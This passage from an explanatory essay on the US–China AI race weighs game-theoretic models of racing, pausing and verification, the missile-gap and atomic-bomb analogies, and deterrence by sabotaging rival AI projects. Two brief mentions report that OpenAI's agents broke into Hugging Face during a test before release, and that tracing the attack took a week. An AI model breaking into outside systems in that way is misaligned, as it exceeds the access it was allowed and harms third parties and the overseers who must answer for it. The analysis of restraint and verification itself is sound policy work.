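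The last danger Katzke and Futerman discuss arises if the winner does control its superintelligence. Whoever ran the American project would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, and might use it to stage a coup. Aschenbrenner hopes that the checks and balances in the US constitution would hold, but he gives no reason why they would constrain the owners of an obedient robot army, and his argument against a Chinese victory relies on the same fear. Katzke and Futerman overstate their case when they say that a project built in a race would necessarily lack public input, since a legislature could demand some even if it had to decide quickly.

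### Does a lead buy time for safety?

A lead in the race improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would treat safety as an important goal, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Members of Congress have mostly used the race to argue for fewer rules. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, calls the result a "deregulation sacrifice".

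The United States may be ahead of China without any American company being far ahead of the others. In the 2013 model, the leader's precautions depend on how close the second-strongest team is, whatever its nationality. Anthropic's delay in November didn't stop Google from releasing new models. A company can't use the national lead to slow down unless the government makes its American competitors slow down too.

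How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose the United States is four years from superintelligence and China is six.

| What the United States does | US arrives in | China arrives in | US lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Speeds up by a year, and China doesn't react | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Speeds up by a year, and China does the same | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years |
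| Delays China by a year | 4 years | 7 years | 3 years |

If the United States speeds up by a year and China doesn't react, the United States gains a year of lead but loses a year of preparation. It could use that lead for safety work at the end of the race, when the systems available to study would be more advanced but also more dangerous. If China also speeds up by a year, the lead stays the same and both countries have a year less to prepare. Delaying China increases the US lead without reducing the time to prepare.

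This supports Amodei's argument for chip controls, and Aschenbrenner's for protecting laboratories from spies, better than it supports the argument for removing safety rules. But the example is simplified. Controls can lead a rival to invest more in its own chips, and a laggard that falls further behind may take greater risks, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a comfortable lead may not last, because a rival has more reason to attack when it has little chance of winning. A race is therefore most peaceful when it is close, but a close race leaves no time for safety. This argument depends on the rival fully understanding what it is about to lose. A rival that doesn't believe in superintelligence wouldn't attack, and the leader could take its time on safety.

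### The missile gap and the German bomb

In two earlier races, historians can check what the rival was really doing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the US–Soviet missile build-up as an example. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon suggested otherwise, and in February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no gap. The United States was well ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now clearly behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then greatly expanded its long-range force.

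People who stood to gain from the fear helped to spread it, including Air Force officers who wanted more missiles. Critics of the AI race see the same pattern. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

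However, the missile gap was mainly a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. A mistake that large is unlikely for China's released AI models, because anyone can download and test many of them. The AI dispute is more about what China wants, which cannot be observed directly.

The initial fear of a German atomic bomb was much more reasonable. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The Americans and British couldn't know that in 1942 German officials would decide a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war. If they had waited for proof and Germany had been close, the consequences could have been terrible. This case is the best historical support for racing against a rival whose plans are uncertain.

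The same history shows how hard it is to stop a race. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because its original purpose no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

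Winning didn't bring a lasting advantage either. Soviet spies had copied important parts of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States failed to use its four-year monopoly to establish an international system of control. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could produce a decisive advantage much faster than a few slowly built bombs could. He also concludes that laboratories need far better security, which is sound whether or not there is a race.

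### Does talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues think American rhetoric could push China into a race it isn't running. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told The Wall Street Journal that an AI arms race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy" because neither side can trust the other to observe limits. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays, also challenges the arms-race framing. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry less that the framing may be inaccurate than that it could bring about the race it describes.

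This is plausible, and a little evidence supports it. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published *Winning the Race*. One Chinese participant said that its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. But this is one person's account, and it describes a setback for safety advocates rather than the start of an AGI programme.

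The effects of American rhetoric are also difficult to separate from the effects of American actions. China's government pressed its companies to build better models in 2024, after ChatGPT had shown what American companies could do and the United States had twice restricted chip exports. Either development would have alarmed Chinese officials even if no American politician had mentioned a race. The timing of China's statements doesn't help much to separate these effects. The Five-Year Plan's reference to general AI came eight months after *Winning the Race*, but the Politburo had already used the same ambiguous term in April 2023.

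Better evidence would be a clear change in China's aims after American rhetoric hardened, with Chinese officials giving that rhetoric as a reason in documents not meant for foreign readers. A race to AGI should also leave signs, such as the government taking control of the best chips, moving leading researchers into secret projects and forbidding companies to publish their models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. This could be an early sign of a race or ordinary caution about spies. Rendall and colleagues still don't see secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

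Supporters of racing also rely on an unproven claim. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a LessWrong post, notes that they usually say China would race whatever the United States did. If so, hostile talk does little harm and American restraint would be dangerous. But they have no example of China racing ahead while the United States held back, because the United States hasn't held back.

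## Can rivals hold back without trusting each other?

Game theorists can study which responses to restraint would be in a rival's interest, whether the rival is a country or a company, but they can't predict how China would respond if the United States held back. Recent models conflict, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a rival does when its competitor slows down.

### Two firms that can change speed

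In the September 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once that AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. This risk continues, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

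A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Suppose α is 0.3 a year, β is 0.2 a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm (g = 0.5). If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by about 10% a year (α − β). If both move only as fast as safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by about 5% a year. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so if the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, pacing is better for both firms once the hazard, the yearly rate of disaster, is above 0.05.

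Even when pacing is better for both firms than racing, it may not be an equilibrium, because each firm might gain by breaking away, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees the other's speed immediately. A firm that broke away would get no lead, because its rival would speed up too, and both would end up racing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever it is at least as good as racing. The firms don't need to trust each other, because the prospect of a race deters each from breaking away.

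However, racing can also be an equilibrium. The danger depends on the most advanced AI, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce it by slowing down alone. A firm that is ahead can, but only until its rival catches up. In the meantime, it gives up half of the 30% growth from its own progress and gets nothing back, because its rival hasn't slowed down. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.15.

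| Hazard | In the example | Which is an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.05 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, two firms can be stuck in a race that both would like to end. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the leader slows down for a while and its rival never does, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, and even this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

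Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. The laggard races until it catches up, and after that both move only as fast as safety research does. A government that wants to stay ahead of China would find that hard to accept.

The firms also have to start holding back early enough. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 and the firms discount future profits at 0.2 a year. If they are level with each other but already ahead of safety research, pausing is better than racing only if safety research can catch up within about 2.3 years.

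### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Each side loses less by pacing when safety research is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.01 and 0.03, so a hazard of 0.1 is now high enough to rule out racing.

That result assumes that the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as AI gets ahead of safety. If the hazard instead rises gradually with the gap between them, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because AI gets ahead more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when g is almost 1. With the profit and discount rates above, racing is an equilibrium at any safety speed if the hazard rises by no more than 0.03 for each year's worth of full-speed development.

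In the model, firms can't speed up safety research themselves, and everyone knows exactly how far that research has progressed. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and the second matters a great deal because two firms can't stay level with a safety threshold they can't locate.

### How hidden models make restraint harder

Laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A rival can't see the model during the lag, so a firm can race in secret. If g is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

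Pacing can then be better for both firms without being an equilibrium. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equation with the rates above gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

| Hazard | Longest lag |
| --- | --- |
| 0.04 | None (pacing fails at any lag) |
| 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |
| 0.16 | No limit |

These lags depend on the speed of growth, discounting and the hazard. If all three were ten times as fast, the 8 months would shrink to 25 days and the 4.1 years to about 5 months. The calculation also assumes that a model does no harm until its developer deploys it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

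Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside a company, as Anthropic has agreed to do, could shorten the lag. This would work only if the company's rivals learned what the evaluators see.

Quickly seeing what a rival does doesn't completely replace trust. In the August 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that news of it arrives with a delay. Each firm would rather stop only after confirming that the other has. If news travels quickly enough, both eventually stop, but past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. The shorter the average delay, the less they overshoot.

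They then add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. If firms think this is likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they are fairly unsure, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. If they are confident that the rival is rational, an endless race becomes very unlikely. At intermediate levels of confidence, slightly faster news can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop and so neither wants to stop unconditionally. Only much faster news makes stopping at once an equilibrium again.

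### When both sides race towards an expected loss

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states can deploy AGI. The first to do so takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe, but a disaster hurts both equally.

Suppose AGI is worth 25 to the winner, deploying it costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state 100. The expected payoffs are:

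- Deploying first: 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10
- Coming second: −0.2 × 100 = −20

Both states expect to lose, but the one that goes first expects to lose less. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −190 and −200, and going first would still be better by 10. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision because a state suffers it whoever deploys.

Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, states rush to deploy once the prize is above 12.5, although it would have to exceed 37.5 to justify the risk to the winner. A worse disaster raises the second threshold but not the first, so the region grows. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms can also race towards AGI when its expected value to them is negative, once the market is above a critical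 size.

The problem gets worse if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first is then better by 20 if a disaster means a loss of 100, and by 110 if it means a loss of 1,000, so the states that fear disaster most are the most eager to deploy.

Tan suggests sharing the prize or penalising unsafe deployment. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would stop the states from rushing unless the prize was above 62.5, the point at which deployment is worth the risk to both states combined. A penalty would have to be 200, twice each state's loss from a disaster, to have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could put up collateral on that scale for a global catastrophe, but smaller penalties would still narrow the range of prizes for which states rush when the combined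 risk isn't worth it.

### When a pause serves each state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses once, to pause or to race. The risk of losing control is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, which plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. A loss of control carries a penalty of C, which can be much greater than 1, whereas Armstrong and colleagues didn't allow a disaster to be worse than the most bitter defeat. The remaining quantity, σ, is uncertainty about the technology and is the mathematical inverse of decisiveness.

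If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If its rival races, it does better by pausing when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Here s is the safety level of a state that races (0.85), B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values of C:

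| Winner's advantage (W) | Decisiveness (1/σ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 5 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 10 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

The three ranges closely resemble Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first row, if a government thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good, it would pause regardless of what its rival did.

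Unequal states behave differently. If one leads by 0.2 in capability, with W at 1 and decisiveness at 10, both race when C is below about 1.4 and both pause when C is above about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

The model understates what states would lose by pausing. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay. A real moratorium could postpone the benefits for decades. If the delay made the outcome of a joint pause a fifth less valuable, the lowest threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6 to 2.4.

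Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are still limited but improving, because people increasingly believe that losing control would be very costly. Their evidence about the public and researchers is reasonable, but their evidence about governments is weaker because it comes mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

### Deterrence by sabotage

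*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states restrain each other with threats. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

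A threat of sabotage is believable only if it is worth carrying out. Suppose a state would lose 10 if its rival built superintelligence and used it against that state, and would lose 4 to retaliation if it sabotaged the rival's project. If sabotage has a 60% chance of working, it prevents an expected loss of 6, which is more than 4, so the threat is believable. If the rival protects its data centres and the chance falls to 30%, sabotage prevents an expected loss of only 3, so the threat is no longer believable.

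Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that racing speeds up both sides and that deterrence would slow them down. But they warn that AI projects may become resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Other critics doubt that the plan would work at all. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that states would have no clear line that a rival must not cross and no reliable way to tell whether it had. It also questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would let a rival gain an insurmountable advantage without acting. They think the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is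 a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show whether the deterrence would be stable.

Apart from Root's model of sabotage and pre-emptive strikes, game theorists have done little to test the plan. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use signalling games to study the related problem of how the United States could persuade rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the sabotage example, a rival that put the chance of such a threat at only 50% would expect sabotage with a 60% chance of success to prevent a loss of 3, and wouldn't attack.

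Patell and Guest find that a promise of this kind is hard to believe. Even an aggressive government would have to lose more by breaking it than it could gain from a decisive military advantage, and damage to its reputation would probably be far too small to outweigh that gain. Even a sincere promise might not survive a change of leaders or the temptation of so much power. But rivals need less reassurance if they doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the United States will get it. Patell and Guest also describe ways to make a threat harder to carry out, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour.

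Reassurance and deterrence can work against each other. MAIM depends on rivals being frightened enough to attack, but reassurance makes them less frightened, which makes their threats less believable. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and colleagues think such an attack is very likely, while a group of RAND researchers thinks it is unlikely.

### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is about whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. Tan compares deploying first with coming second, but leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose each state gets 0 if both wait. A state that expects its rival to keep waiting will then wait too, because deploying would give it −10.

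This version turns the original game into a stag hunt. The harm from a disaster matters again, and greater harm now favours restraint. If the harm is only 20, deploying first is worth 6, so the state deploys. If it is above 50, deploying is worth less than 0, so both states can hold back.

Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. If so, the pessimistic result follows. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result when firms believe their rival will probably never stop. Their hopeful result requires a rival that sees the other firm slow down and has time to respond. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states have no chance to respond, but a state that pauses still removes the risk that its own victory would bring disaster, so how bad a disaster would be affects its choice.

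A rival's response may also change as AGI gets closer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind can still punish the leader by racing. In Tan's, the game ends when somebody deploys AGI, so no punishment is possible afterwards.

### What verification would have to reveal, and how fast

For pacing to work, each side has to know how capable the other's internal models are and how fast they are improving. Inspectors who checked only released products would miss most of this. The two sides also need an agreed measure of progress in safety research. Without one, both could report their speed honestly and still disagree about whether it was safe.

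Evidence of cheating has to reach a rival before the cheater can build a lead that the rival can't undo. A delay of months might be acceptable early in a race, but even a few weeks might be too long near the end if AI is speeding up its own development. An inspector who relied on a company's own reports could lose more time. OpenAI, for example, took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

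Tan argues that good monitoring would calm a race while AGI was still far off, because a leader that knew its rival couldn't deploy soon could take its time. But a laggard that saw the leader about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser, so that the laggard has less to fear from losing.

Deterrence by sabotage requires even more information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a sabotage regime would be stable only if each side could see enough of its rival's projects and was able to disrupt them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the plan allows for. A state might attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one. Detailed inspections could reduce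 both errors, but they would also show a potential attacker where to strike.

Inspectors also can't tell what a future government will do with a system it already has. That matters much more if one country reaches superintelligence first and asks the rest to rely on its promises than under Fudenberg and Koh's kind of pacing, in which neither side gets far enough ahead to dominate the other. Nothing announced so far, including the planned US–China incident channel, would let either government see the other's unreleased models.
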